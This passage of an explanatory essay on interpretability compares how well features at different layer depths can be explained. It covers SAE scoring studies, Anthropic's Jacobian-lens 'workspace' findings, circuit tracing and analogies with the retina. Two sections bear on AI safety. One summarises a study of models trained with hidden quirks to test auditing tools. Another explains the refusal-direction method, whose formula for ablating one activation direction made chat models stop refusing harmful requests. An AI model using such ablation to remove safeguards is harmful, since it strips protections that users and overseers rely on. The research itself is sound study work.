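Liu and colleagues checked the judging. A second language model agreed with the original judge on 87% of pass decisions for output scores and 80% for functional scores. On a sample of 40 features, two human researchers agreed with the functional pass decisions 95% and 92.5% of the time. But a pass required only a 4 out of 5. If the functional test had required a 5, only 16% of the features would have passed every test.

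### Where the middle layers do worse

Results differed for a second model, Qwen3-1.7B. Liu and colleagues took 20 features from each of five of its 28 layers and again had the agent revise its descriptions. Coverage was 0.78 at the first layer, 0.54 at layer 7, 0.68 at layer 14, 0.62 at layer 21 and 0.90 at the last layer. When the agent could reuse lessons from its work on Gemma, coverage rose at all five layers but was still highest at the last layer and lowest at layer 7. The samples are small, but the results don't fit a steady decline with depth.

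He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, also found a dip, but halfway through the network. They trained a language model to turn a feature's direction into a description. Training rewarded a description when another model could use it to write sentences that strongly activate the feature. They tested the trained model on Gemma-2-9B at depths of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

All the scores peaked at 30% depth and dipped at 50% depth. The input score then recovered to more than 80% and stayed there, while the output score kept falling and was lowest at 90% depth.

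The dip was far larger in Gemma-2-27B. At layer 10, the descriptions passed the input test for 83% of features and the output test for 68%. At layer 22, in the middle of the network, they passed for 51% and 38%. In the output test, a judge sees three sets of texts, one produced by amplifying the feature and two by amplifying random other features, and has to pick the one that matches the description. A judge who guessed would be right a third of the time, so 38% is only slightly better than chance.

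The trained explainer isn't the only cause of this, because GPT-5's descriptions also passed the output test less often at layer 22 (40% of features) than at layer 10 (62%). He et al. suggest that middle-layer features are inherently harder to put into words. That may be right, but the SAE could also be worse at layer 22. If its dictionary directions don't match what the model represents, even a perfect explainer has nothing clear to describe.

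#### Why the two studies disagree about late layers

The output score before revision was highest about 90% of the way through the model in Gemma-2-2B, but lowest at that depth in Gemma-2-9B. I would not expect the difference in model size to reverse the result, and the two tests have different requirements.

Liu and colleagues wrote a separate description of each feature's effect and checked it against the words that immediately became more or less likely. The study by He and colleagues used a single description for both the feature's input and its effect, and the training rewarded only how well that description predicted the input. The researchers then judged longer texts that the model wrote from openings such as "I think".

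A single description works for both a feature's input and its output only if the feature has the same meaning on both sides, and often it doesn't. Among 215 features whose input and output descriptions both passed, Liu and colleagues found the same concept on both sides in only 29%. In 64% the concepts were different but related. For example, one feature in layer 12 is active on text about tourism and makes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai more likely. In the remaining 7% they found no connection, as with a feature in layer 0 that is active on the word "progress" and promotes British spellings and words like "whilst".

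He and colleagues also found signs of this trade-off in their own method. When they let the explainer choose from more candidate descriptions, always preferring those that activated the feature most, the descriptions got better at activating it and worse at predicting its effects. The output score at 90% may therefore be low because descriptions of a late feature's input are a poor guide to its output, rather than because its output is hard to describe.

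### Evidence from image models

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted OpenAI's method to images. They divided each photograph into a grid of 16 squares and had one model caption every square. They then gave a language model the captions and a feature's activity, and had it describe the feature and use that description to predict the feature's activity on other photographs.

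One study compared four layers of DINOv2, a vision model, on photographs of birds and concluded that earlier layers are more interpretable. Its explanation scores support this only weakly. They were 0.30 at layer 2, 0.40 at layer 5, 0.30 at layer 8 and 0.35 at the final layer. Layer 5 scored higher than the final layer, but layers 2 and 8 scored lower.

A different measure, the similarity of the images that activate a feature, fits their conclusion better. It fell from 0.061 at layer 2 to 0.055 and 0.045, then rose to 0.050 at the end. But the two measures didn't correlate across their experiments, so it isn't clear that both measure interpretability. All these results also come from one model, one type of SAE and one set of photographs.

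The explanation score may understate how explainable early layers are, because the language model works from captions rather than pixels. A caption for a sixteenth of a photograph might mention brown feathers or rippling water, but it is unlikely to mention a short edge at 40 degrees. If a feature responds to such edges, the language model lacks the information to describe it, though someone looking at the pixels might explain it easily.

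The evidence from InceptionV1 is more encouraging but less systematic. In 2024 Gorton, who had found the missing curve detectors, also trained SAEs on all of the network's layers. She reported that the features looked good throughout, and that she had found interpretable ones even in the last module, mixed5b. This counts against the idea that SAEs only work on early vision. But she didn't report a score for each layer, so good features could still be much rarer in some layers than in others.

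*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) shows examples of features spread over more than one layer, which is a further complication. An SAE trained on a single layer would capture only part of such a feature. The paper suggests automated explanation for studying the network on a larger scale, which would also allow a proper comparison of the layers.

### What the scores favour

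If input-side scores fall with depth, part of the fall could come from how researchers measure them. Olah's team found early vision easier to study because it is close to the input, and that closeness helps automatic tests too. If a feature responds to a particular word, a language model can easily write ten sentences that contain the word and ten that don't. If the feature responds to something that depends on a whole paragraph, the model has to write suitable paragraphs, and a correct description might fail because the test prompts are bad.

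Liu and colleagues provide a small example. To find out what activates a feature, they fed the model nearly all of its 256,000 tokens, one at a time. None of these tokens activated one feature in layer 18, but 39 of them, including "flawless" and "reassurance", did when the word "Despite" came first. The agent asked for extra searches of this kind for only five of 100 features, 20 from each layer, and all five were in layer 18.

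Output-side scores have the opposite bias, favoring late layers. A feature in a late layer affects the output more directly because fewer steps remain between them. An older method that describes features by the words they promote scored 0.11 at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.46 at layer 24, with no revision. The logit lens also does worse in early layers, because it treats their activity as if it were already in the form that the final layer uses. The newer Jacobian lens works better in early layers because it corrects for changes in this form from layer to layer.

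This may be why the middle layers do worst in some of these studies, since both kinds of test are harder far from either end of the network. The low scores don't show that the features themselves are harder to understand. But the bias can't explain every result. Coverage in Qwen was highest at the last layer, the farthest from the input, perhaps because many features there correspond to a particular next word, and it is easy to write a sentence in which that word comes next.

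A description can also score highly while missing some of what a feature responds to. Liu and colleagues describe a feature in layer 18 for which a public database listed 45 examples, mostly of the English word "the". When they searched single tokens, they found others that activate it, including Italian words for "in the", such as "nella". The description "Italian prepositional articles" then scored a perfect 1.0 for both coverage and boundary rejection, although it leaves out the English examples. The test prompts came from the description and its close neighbours, so they never included the feature's other uses. Lettvin's objection to testing the retina with spots of light applies here too, since a test can confirm a rule that is true but misleading.

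#### The model matters as well as the layer

Other tools are used to find out what a model has learned, rather than to describe individual features. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have a hidden quirk, such as a preference for Italian food or a belief in false facts about baking, and tested four of these tools on them. They used several training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

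The tools' success still depended heavily on how a model had acquired its quirk. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity, identified the quirk 41% of the time in the original models but only 16% of the time in models that had learned the same quirks by imitating the originals' outputs. The ranking of training methods also varied across quirks, tools and the two base models.

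This makes it risky to draw conclusions about depth from one model. If a tool can work much better on one of two models that behave alike, a difference between two layers of one model may not hold in another model. Szablewski and colleagues also tried each tool at two or three layers and reported the best result. That is reasonable for comparing training methods, but someone looking for an unknown quirk couldn't choose the layer this way, because they would need to know the quirk to tell which result was best.

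### Putting the explanations together

Explanations of early layers form a compositional base only if they help predict what later layers do, so good descriptions of separate features aren't enough. Small gaps in the explanations can also accumulate across layers. In the earlier example, explanations that kept 95% of what matters at each of 20 layers would leave only 36% if the losses multiplied.

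For a transformer this is only a rough guide, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. Suppose 20 layers add unrelated contributions of equal size, and the explanation of each captures 95% of its variance. If the errors just stay in the stream, the explanations also capture 95% of the variance in the final sum. The errors don't multiply, because layer 3's contribution doesn't have to pass through the explanations of layers 4 to 20.

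In practice, later layers take these errors in as part of their input. Some layers will ignore them, while others will make them worse. For example, if a small error makes an attention head attend to the wrong word, the head may copy completely wrong information. The true figure could therefore be anywhere between 36% and 95%, or even below 36%.

The scores from Gemma-2-2B illustrate another way in which gaps add up. Suppose a behaviour depends on a chain of five features, one from each layer that Liu and colleagues tested. If a pass in one layer is independent of a pass in the others, the chance that all five have a passing explanation is

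0.84 × 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.78 × 0.90 ≈ 0.32

Although 80% of the features passed overall, about two thirds of chains of five features would contain at least one that didn't. Even five passing explanations might not be enough, because the output descriptions cover a feature's effect on the model's next word, whereas explaining a chain requires knowing each feature's effect on the next feature.

#### Anthropic's replacement model

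The most direct test is to replace part of a model with its explanation and see whether the model still works. Anthropic researchers did this in 2025 as part of a method called circuit tracing. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLPs' outputs at that layer and all later ones. They then replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer language model with these features.

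The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's about half of the time. On average, the features missed roughly a tenth of the variance in the original MLPs' outputs. If 90% survived at each layer and the losses compounded, only about 15% would be left after 18 layers, so agreement on half of the tokens looks better than this simple calculation would suggest.

The two numbers measure different things, though. Many next tokens are easy to guess, so even a damaged model can get them right. The replacement model also kept the original attention heads, which are a large part of what needs explaining. Still, a model that disagrees with the original on half of its predictions does not fully explain it.

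To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore added an error term at each layer and token to supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also fixed the attention patterns to those of the original model. The replacement then gives exactly the original's output, but only by construction, and the error terms have no interpretation. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, the features missed about a fifth of the variance in the MLPs' outputs, which the error terms had to supply.

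Researchers can still use such a model to trace which features influence one another on a given prompt, then test the result by changing those features in the original model. But when an important path runs through an error term, the explanation stops there, even if every feature before and after the error term is well described.

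## Whether deeper layers do a different kind of computation

When an explanation of a deep layer stops at an error term, the missing part could be more of what researchers have already found near the input, or something that the early layers give them no reason to look for. The argument from early layers depends on the first, because its second premise is that deeper features are combinations of earlier ones, and its third is that the same kinds of features occur throughout the network.

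### What a difference in kind would be

Every layer of a transformer has an attention part and an MLP, so in one sense all layers do the same kind of computation. Deeper features represent different things from early ones, but that alone doesn't make the computation different in kind. InceptionV1 detects edges, then curves, then wheels, then cars, and each step combines features in much the same way as the one before.

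A deeper layer does a different kind of computation if its features have a function or format that nobody would expect from a complete catalogue of the early features. Similarly, a computer's adding circuits and the memory its programs share both consist of logic gates, but someone who had catalogued every adding circuit would have no reason to expect a shared memory.

A difference in kind would count against premise 3 but not necessarily against premise 2.

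### Words a model is ready to produce

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, provides the main evidence that deeper layers do a different kind of computation. According to the study, Claude can report on, control and reason with a small set of its representations, while a much larger volume of its processing is automatic. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

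They found these representations with the Jacobian lens, mentioned earlier as an improvement on the logit lens. It measures what a small change in a layer's activity does to the model's later output. If h(l, t) is the residual stream at layer l and token t, the lens uses the matrix

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for t′ at or after t

Each entry of the matrix J(l) is how much one number in the final stream changes when one number at layer l changes slightly. The researchers averaged these values over 1,000 texts. To read a layer, they multiply its activity by J(l) and then apply the model's usual final conversion, which produces a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same conversion without first multiplying by J(l).

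The averaging separates what a direction stands for from what the model does with it in one text. Suppose a push along some direction raises the later score of "spider" by 1 in each of four texts. The same push raises the score of "eight" by 2 in one text about legs, but doesn't change it in the other three. The average increase is 1 for "spider" and 0.5 for "eight", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

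The lens assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. J-space is all the activity that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can add up to. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in a layer's activity.

The lens often shows words that appear in neither the input nor the output. In one test, the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The copied text showed no trace of the calculation, but the lens showed "nine" and then, in deeper layers, "seven". The lens also picks up words that the model is about to write. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) mathematically separates the lens's readings into short-range predictions and a sparse set of concepts, and reports that this makes the lens better at finding intermediate concepts.

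### Changing the words

These readings might only reflect a computation that happens elsewhere, so the researchers tried changing the activity behind them. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers swapped the activity along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest alone. For example, if the activity was 3 for "spider" and 0.2 for "ant", it became 0.2 for "spider" and 3 for "ant". The model then answered 6 instead of 8.

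They repeated this on 50 questions with one unspoken step. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the "spider" concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer "8", so the model seems to use the concept before it computes the answer. If the concept swap worked only because the "spider" direction contains a little of the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

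The researchers also computed a direction for each unspoken concept without the lens, using the model's average activity on texts that imply the concept. They split this direction into a part inside J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically carried 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers held the matching J-space activity fixed. Most of the remainder's effect therefore also passed through J-space.

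The model can use one representation for several purposes. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers differently.

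#### What doesn't go through J-space

Other tasks hardly depend on J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space. When they asked it to name the language, it answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

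A second experiment used the character count, the best-understood early-layer result in a language model. When Sonnet 4.5 only had to continue a text with line breaks in the right places, no numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties didn't move the breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the text, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

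This is the clearest sign of a different kind of computation. The model represents the count in both cases, but it uses a second format when it has to do something unusual with the count. Even a complete explanation of the counting mechanism, including the curve in six dimensions, would give no reason to expect that second format.

The researchers also removed J-space content more broadly, by setting the activity along the ten strongest lens directions to zero at every token across a band of layers. They left out directions for words the model was about to write. Scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed, but accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to nearly zero when the band was widest. Summaries, translations and analogies became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much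 less if the model could write out its steps.

The researchers removed ten J-space directions, but about 25 are typically active at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates this by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely.

The ablation results may only show that harder tasks break more easily under any damage, especially since the lens is designed to find directions with large effects on the output. The swaps are better evidence because the same change to the same text altered one answer but not another.

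### Which layers have it

The researchers number Claude's layers from 0 to 100 by relative depth and place the workspace between about 38 and 92. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens returns mostly noise. From about layer 38, its readings concentrate on a few words and stay similar from one token to the next. In the last few layers, they switch to the word the model is about to write. By this account, only the middle layers have the property.

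These measurements all depend on the lens, so they can't show whether the early layers lack such content or the lens fails to read it. The researchers say they don't know which is true. An average over many texts may become useless if too many layers separate the activity from the output. Barez and colleagues list the restricted range of layers as a limitation of the method.

One experiment avoided the problem. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of the embeddings of two countries, A and B. They then measured how far the activity lay along the line from pure B to pure A:

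position = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

In the early layers, an input's position followed the mixture, so an input that was 30% A lay roughly 30% of the way along. From about layer 38, inputs lay near one end or the other. This change is visible without the lens, but the result doesn't rule out content in earlier layers that the model could put into words.

A lens can miss meaningful content, depending on where it is aimed. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, applied the Jacobian lens to Ouro, a model that runs its 48 layers four times in a row. A lens aimed at the end of the fourth run showed only punctuation during the first three. When they aimed a separate lens at the end of each run, they found meaningful content from the second run onwards.

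Researchers using other methods also find that the middle of a network differs from its ends. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) examined models writing the same programs in several programming languages. In the middle layers, what a program computed explained more of the variance in activity than the language did, while in earlier and later layers the language explained more. These findings agree on the general pattern but not on an exact border.

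### Dehaene and Naccache's commentary

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They included the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory that the word "workspace" comes from. In that theory, the brain's many specialised circuits work in parallel and share a small amount of information through a common channel.

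Dehaene and Naccache see close parallels. J-space holds a small selection of what the model represents, many parts of the network can use its content, and routine processing continues without it. They were struck that training produced this division without anyone building it into the architecture.

They also list differences:

- In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. The first draft of the study hadn't shown this, and the researchers added the experiment with mixed countries while discussing the draft with them. They consider the question still open.
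- The estimate of 25 active concepts is far above the three or four that people can usually hold in mind. Further tests suggested that many of the 25 were aspects of the same idea, with one or two separate ideas per layer and about six in total.
- Their theory predicts dedicated neurons with long fibres, whereas in Claude the same units carry J-space content and everything else.
- A transformer has no counterpart to the loops that sustain activity in the cortex, although its successive layers might do part of the same job.

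Because J-space has no dedicated units, even a complete neuron-by-neuron catalogue could miss it.

Dehaene and Naccache also prompted an experiment that found differences within the workspace band. The researchers gave the model a passage that hinted at a concept, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre to suggest France, and asked it to name either the concept or something else of the same kind. Removing the concept's direction from the later workspace layers made the model less likely to say the word in both cases. Removing it from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected naming the concept, but when the model was asked for something else, it wrongly said the concept about five times as often. A representation's function can therefore change with depth even when its label stays the same.

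In a separate commentary, Butlin and colleagues accept that some representations are privileged but doubt that they form a single system, because several unrelated mechanisms might each make some information available for report. They point out that the lens would tend to find widely influential directions in either case.

### Features acting on features

The evidence that deep layers continue the work of earlier ones also comes from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) uses circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

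A group of features for Dallas activates a group for Texas. The words "capital" and "state" activate another group, which makes the names of capitals in general more likely. Together, the Texas and capital features activate features that promote the word "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, but more weakly.

A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how this works. Suppose the Austin feature receives 2 from Texas, 2 from the capital group and 0.5 directly from Dallas, and has a threshold of 3:

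Austin = max(2 + 2 + 0.5 − 3, 0) = 1.5

If either the Texas features or the capital features are missing, the sum is −0.5 and the activity is 0. This is an "and" of two inputs, much like InceptionV1's car detector. The researchers tested this account by replacing the Texas features with California features recorded from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This piece of deep behaviour is a short chain of ordinary steps, but it only partly supports a compositional base. The early features represent the word "Dallas" but not the fact that Dallas is in Texas. That fact is in the weights between the early features and the later ones, so a catalogue of early features would miss it. The researchers also said that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also doesn't explain why the model moves information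 from one word to another.

#### One account or two?

The Texas features and the "spider" direction both look like unspoken intermediate steps that researchers can replace. Nanda, who also wrote a commentary, interprets J-space in this way, as a "working memory" for the intermediate steps of an ordinary circuit.

His example shows why a shared format might develop. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up basketball, Chicago and other facts at once, before it is clear which of them the text will require. Many later circuits might need the fact about basketball, and many other names could lead to it, so it is efficient for all these circuits to use one direction for basketball. A shared direction has no such advantage for information that only one circuit needs, which would fit the case of the line breaks.

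On this view, ordinary features acting on other features produce the workspace, and what is new is how the rest of the network uses it. Wang and Reid's study supports this. Besides Ouro, they examined Huginn, a model with two opening layers, four middle layers that it runs 16 times, and two final layers. Every run uses the same weights, so the later runs can't contain any operation that the first one lacks. A workspace still formed in both models. In Huginn, the amount of content stayed about the same across all 16 runs, rather than content appearing only after the first third.

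The evidence from other models is weaker. Nanda's group repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. Swaps weakly changed the model's reports, and the lens found intermediate concepts in other languages. The division into early, middle and final layers was less clear than in Claude. The tests with arithmetic and rhymes failed, which Nanda thinks may be because the replication had mistakes or the model is less capable. On questions with an unspoken step, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the concept, possibly because the questions were too easy.

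#### Does more depth mean more steps?

A longer chain of operations should take up more layers, and it did in one arithmetic example from the workspace study, where Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The lens ranked 21 highest at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for the same pattern in Llama 3.1 and didn't find it. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the later layers' contributions. From these effects, they calculated the average depth of the layers that mattered. The average was no greater for questions with more steps or for harder maths problems.

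However, problems with different numbers of steps can have the same average layer even if the model does the steps in order. If a two-step problem uses layers 40 and 60, and a three-step problem uses layers 40, 50 and 60, the average is 50 for both. Csordás and colleagues also examined single arithmetic problems, and found that later steps didn't occur in later layers there either. The difference may lie in the models, since small models they trained from scratch on maths did use more layers for later steps. Models may develop such ordered chains only if they are good enough at the task or practise it enough.

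In the Llama models, layers in the second half had little effect on one another or on later tokens, and mostly adjusted the prediction of the next word. This is another difference between earlier and deeper layers, though it makes the deeper ones look less interesting. The finding partly conflicts with the workspace study, whose band extends to layer 92, although the attention heads that pass J-space content to later tokens are mostly in the first half of that band.

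Csordás and colleagues also tried to predict the activity in each layer of a deeper Qwen model from each layer of a smaller one, using a linear map. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. They concluded that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. This is evidence about the effect of adding layers, but it doesn't show that early and deep layers within one model are alike, since both models could go through the same series of different stages.

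These results are more consistent with premise 2 than with premise 3. Every deep operation researchers have found could be a combination of earlier features and stored facts. But they have also found a deep function, a store that many circuits share, which the known early features gave no reason to expect.

### Deep mechanisms found first

Several of the best-known results about deeper layers came from researchers who had no account of the early ones. For example, in 2022 Wang and colleagues described a circuit that identifies indirect objects in GPT-2 Small. They began at the output, with the attention heads that directly raise the score of the correct name, "Mary", over the repeated name, "John". Most of these heads are in the last quarter of the network. They then looked for other heads that control where the first group attends, and found some that steer it away from the repeated name.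 They reached the early heads that detect the repetition only after that. They concentrated on attention and left the MLPs unexplained.

Later researchers corrected and extended the circuit without first explaining the early layers either. Wang and colleagues had found heads that, puzzlingly, lower the score of the right name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues showed in *Copy Suppression* (2023) that one of these heads has the general job of lowering the score of a word that the model is already about to repeat from earlier in the text. In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that how well such a circuit scores at reproducing the model's behaviour depends heavily on how researchers remove the rest of the network. This weakens the claim that the 26 heads are the right list, but not the evidence for what the main heads do.

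The second example needed even less knowledge of the early layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream while a model read harmful and harmless requests, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

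The researchers did this at many layers, chose the direction that worked best, and scaled it to length 1 to get r. To remove this direction, they replaced the activity h with h − (r · h)r at every layer. This sets the component of h along r to 0 and leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged. The models then mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests.

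The claim that only one direction controls refusal has held up less well. Wollschläger and colleagues reported in 2025 that several independent directions can control refusal in the same model. Also in 2025, Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. These corrections also came from further work on the same deep-layer activity.

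The workspace study followed the same order, because the Jacobian lens starts from the words a model can produce. In all three cases, researchers started from an output they could measure and worked backwards, much as Ewert started from the toad's behaviour. Researchers can therefore study deeper layers before they have finished studying the early ones.

Early-layer work still gave the workspace researchers a test case for their new tool, the lens, although they didn't build an explanation of the workspace from it. They needed a quantity that a model was known to use without being asked about it, and the study of line breaks had already found one. Without that study, the absence of numbers from the lens's output could have meant that the model wasn't counting at all.

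Starting at the output also limits researchers to finding only what matters for the behaviour and the prompts they chose. The refusal direction shows that a model is about to refuse, but not which properties of a request set this off. To predict whether the model will still refuse a reworded harmful request, researchers would have to trace the direction's causes back towards the input, which would require understanding the earlier layers.

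## Whether the retina is a fair comparison for early layers

The history of the retina suggests an argument about artificial networks:

1. Researchers misjudged the retina.
2. The early layers of artificial networks resemble the retina.

Therefore, researchers may be misjudging the early layers too.

The first premise is true, at least for the decades when the filter account prevailed. The second is too vague to test as stated, because any two systems resemble each other in some way. The comparison depends on whether early layers share the causes of the mistake about the retina. The retina contained computations that the filter account left out, and physiologists tested it in ways that couldn't reveal them. An early layer might share only one of these causes. It might contain few such computations, in which case crude tests would miss little, or researchers might test it well enough to find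 the ones it has.

### What researchers can measure

The most obvious difference between a retina and an artificial network is how much of each researchers can observe. In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) built one of the most detailed recent models of a retina from salamander ganglion cells' responses to 50 minutes of images. They repeated their test sequence only five to ten times. To check what happens between the light and the ganglion cells, they had recordings from 43 interneurons, all from other retinas, and they didn't know whether 10 of these were bipolar or amacrine cells.

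Gorton, by contrast, could collect about 5 billion samples of activity from InceptionV1. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight, repeat an input and get the same result, or delete a neuron and put it back. If a model of a neuron predicts its activity badly, noise can't be the reason.

This makes it much less likely that a family of neurons will go unnoticed, as the mouse's approach-sensitive cells did until 2009. But researchers still have to choose the inputs and guess what a quantity is for. Gurnee and colleagues had complete access to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but their first attempt to explain its line breaks failed.

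### What the retina has to do

The retina also has to compress its signal, a constraint that early layers mostly lack. The optic nerve has far fewer fibres than the eye has receptors, and the brain never gets whatever the ganglion cells leave out. InceptionV1's first layer instead expands the signal, turning a photograph's 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers into 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816.

A transformer's residual stream doesn't narrow from layer to layer, so a later layer can still do a computation that an early layer didn't, using the same information. The retina is different because the brain can't recover visual information that the ganglion cells leave out.

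The tasks differ too. Evolution shaped the retina for survival, and the most common ganglion cell in the mouse seems to act as an alarm for predators overhead. InceptionV1 was trained only to name what is in a photograph. Most of the functions that the filter account leaves out involve movement or timing, and a single photograph contains neither, so InceptionV1 can't have a counterpart to the object-motion cell. This objection is weaker for language models, which receive their input as a sequence.

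### A retina with more or less brain behind it

Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, tested how much such constraints matter. They trained small image classifiers with a "retina" followed by a "brain". The retina had two convolutional layers, the first with 32 channels (filters that the network applies across the whole image) and the second with 1, 2, 4 or 32. The brain had up to four convolutional layers with 32 channels each, then two ordinary layers that produced scores for ten categories, such as horses and trucks. They trained each design ten times on greyscale photographs, with different random starting weights, and trained both parts together.

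To find a unit's receptive field, they measured how much its activity changes when each pixel of a blank image changes slightly. Physiologists average the noise stimuli that precede a spike, which gives the same result when the noise is very faint.

#### What a narrow output does

The network learned its receptive fields through training. When its retina had 32 output channels, most of the retina's output units responded to edges at a particular orientation. When the retina had four or fewer channels, its output units had centre-surround receptive fields, and oriented units appeared in the first layer of the network's brain. These oriented units drew mainly on centre-surround units lined up along the edge, as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for V1.

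Lindsey and colleagues also tested a network with a second narrow stage, like the LGN in animals. That stage developed centre-surround fields too, and oriented fields appeared one layer later. In another version, they let every retinal unit have its own weights, so only the number of units was limited, not the number of types. The units still developed centre-surround fields and fell into an ON group and an OFF group.

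The model retina's output was "narrow" only relative to the layer after it. With four channels, it had four numbers for every pixel, so it was larger than the image. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the crucial factor is the expansion that follows, from a few signals to many. InceptionV1 has no such expansion after its first layer, because its second layer has only a quarter as many outputs. This is consistent with its first layer having Gabor filters, which are oriented.

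So the first layers of InceptionV1 look more like V1 than like the retina. Researchers still can't explain much of what V1 does, though, so this resemblance does little to ease worries about misjudging those layers.

#### What a deeper brain does

The researchers then varied the number of layers in the brain and measured how well a weighted sum of the pixels could predict the retina's output. With a narrow output, the retina became more linear as the brain got deeper. For a one-channel retina with four brain layers, a linear model explained about 90% of the variance in its output.

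They explain this as a trade-off. A retina with few outputs can either pass on as much of the picture as possible or start sorting it into categories. Passing on the picture works better when the layers behind the retina are good at sorting. Two further measurements fit this explanation. The researchers could reconstruct the original image more accurately from the output of retinas with deep brains, while the categories were easier to tell apart in the output of retinas with shallow brains. The trade-off also appeared within single networks, where the more linear of four channels separated the categories less well.

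This would explain some of the differences between species. P cells, which are nearly linear, make up about half of all ganglion cells in primates and over 95% in the central retina. In frogs and salamanders, which have much smaller brains, the retina should do more of the sorting. The evidence is mixed, though, because primates also have strongly nonlinear ganglion cells. Lindsey and colleagues suggested recording complete populations of ganglion cells in several species while showing them the same natural scenes, which would be a much better test.

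If the same trade-off applies to artificial networks in general, a deep network's early layers may be simpler than a frog's retina. That would weaken the warning about early layers, but it would also move the complicated work into deeper layers, where understanding the early ones does less to explain it.

There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this. The steady trend appeared only when the retina's output was narrow; with 32 output channels, linearity peaked when the brain had one convolutional layer. Transformers have no such narrow stage, and 96 layers is far more than four. Claude 3.5 Haiku also represents character counts along a twisting curve in its first two layers, despite the many layers that follow.

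A nearly linear stage can also be useful. Lindsey and colleagues replaced a trained retina with its best linear approximation and retrained the deep brain behind it. The first brain layer still separated the categories much better than the first layer of a network trained directly on the photographs. The linear retina did little to separate the categories itself, but it put the images into a form that the next layer could separate easily. Someone who studied only the retina would see a simple filter and could miss why it helps.

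### Big retinas or little brains

Another way to compare the systems is by how responses to different patterns are spread across their units. In *Population encoding of stimulus features along the visual hierarchy*, Dyballa, Rudzite and colleagues (2024) recorded responses to the same moving patterns in mouse retinas and in V1 of living mice. The patterns were coarse stripes, fine stripes, and light or dark dots and short lines, each drifting in eight directions. The researchers then made a map on which each point is a neuron, and neurons lie close together if they respond to similar patterns with similar timing.

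The 1,149 retinal cells formed clusters. In several of these, the cells' receptive fields covered the retina like tiles, which is the usual sign of a single cell type. The 640 V1 neurons spread out with no clear gaps, and their preferences changed gradually across the map.

The researchers made the same kind of map for 2,000 units from ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 layers. Its units were even more clustered than the retina's. Two networks that other researchers had designed to model the mouse's visual system also looked more like the retina than like V1. Dyballa and colleagues concluded that such networks are "more like big retinas than little brains".

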